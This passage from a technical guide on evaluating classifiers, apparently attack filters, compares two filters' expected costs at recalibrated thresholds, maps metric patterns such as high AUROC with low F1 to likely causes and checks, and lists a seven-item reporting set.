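| Real messages, threshold reset to 5% FPR | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Real messages, threshold reset to 1% FPR | 1.07 | 0.54 |

X would have had the lower expected cost at the original thresholds. On real messages, X has a higher expected cost at either threshold than having no filter, and Y at 1% is clearly the best option. The final decision depends on one number, but the developer could calculate it correctly only after measuring the realised false positive rate. X's results on left-out datasets suggest it would also miss more new kinds of attack, which would increase its expected cost further.

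### From patterns to causes

The same reasoning applies to other combinations of results. The causes below are only likely, so each has a check that could confirm or rule it out.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| High AUROC, low F1 | Badly placed threshold, or rare positives | Calculate F1 at other thresholds and precision at the expected prevalence |
| High F1, low balanced accuracy | Test set consists mostly of positives | Compare with the F1 for flagging everything |
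| High AUROC, low recall at 1% FPR | Positives score just below the highest negatives, or the classifier misses whole families of attack | Read the highest-scoring negatives and calculate recall for each family |
| Realised FPR far above its target | Calibration data unlike the data in use, or too few of them | Compare with the range expected by chance, then recalibrate and measure recall again |
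| High cross-validated AUROC, low AUROC on left-out datasets | Shortcuts, or labels that mean different things | Calculate AUROC within each dataset and read a sample of errors |
| Low pooled AUROC, high AUROC within each dataset | Scores run higher on some datasets than on others | Compare the best threshold for each dataset |
| High silhouette, low AUROC on left-out datasets | Groups reflect the source, not the class | Calculate the silhouette within datasets that contain both classes |
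| Low calibration error, low AUROC | Scores close to the prevalence for every input | Compare the Brier score with that of a constant prediction |
| Good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, poor at detecting errors | The score measures novelty, not the risk of a wrong answer | Calculate AUROC for right against wrong answers on familiar data |

There can be more than one cause. If X's developer had only recalibrated, the false positive rate would have looked correct, and the developer might not have noticed the loss of recall.

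### A minimal reporting set

Maier-Hein and colleagues hold that a single metric typically can't cover the requirements of a real problem, and recommend choosing metrics from different families. The examples above support this advice. For a classifier that other people may use, a report needs at least seven items:

1. **The four counts at the threshold in use**, with a statement of which class is positive. Readers can then work out the expected cost for their own prevalence and cost ratio.
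2. **AUROC**, because the four counts cannot separate a poor ranking from a badly placed threshold.
3. **Recall at a stated low false positive rate**, with a confidence interval, because AUROC is a poor guide to it. The operator's limit on false alarms should determine the rate.
4. **The realised false positive rate on data from the intended use**, with the size and source of the calibration set. Without it, nobody knows which operating point the threshold will produce.
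5. **The result on each left-out dataset**, including the worst, because a random split hides reliance on the source and an average hides failures. For an OOD detector, the equivalent is a separate result for each near-OOD and far-OOD set.
6. **The number of training runs and the spread between them**, because the best of many runs can look good by chance.
7. **The main measure and minimum conditions, with the date they were fixed**, because readers otherwise can't tell whether the developer chose them to suit the results.

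A developer with a particular operator in mind should also report the expected cost over that operator's plausible range of cost ratios. If people will act on the probabilities themselves, the report should also include the Brier score. The minimum set can leave out the silhouette and similar measures, because they help explain a result but do not measure how often the classifier is wrong.
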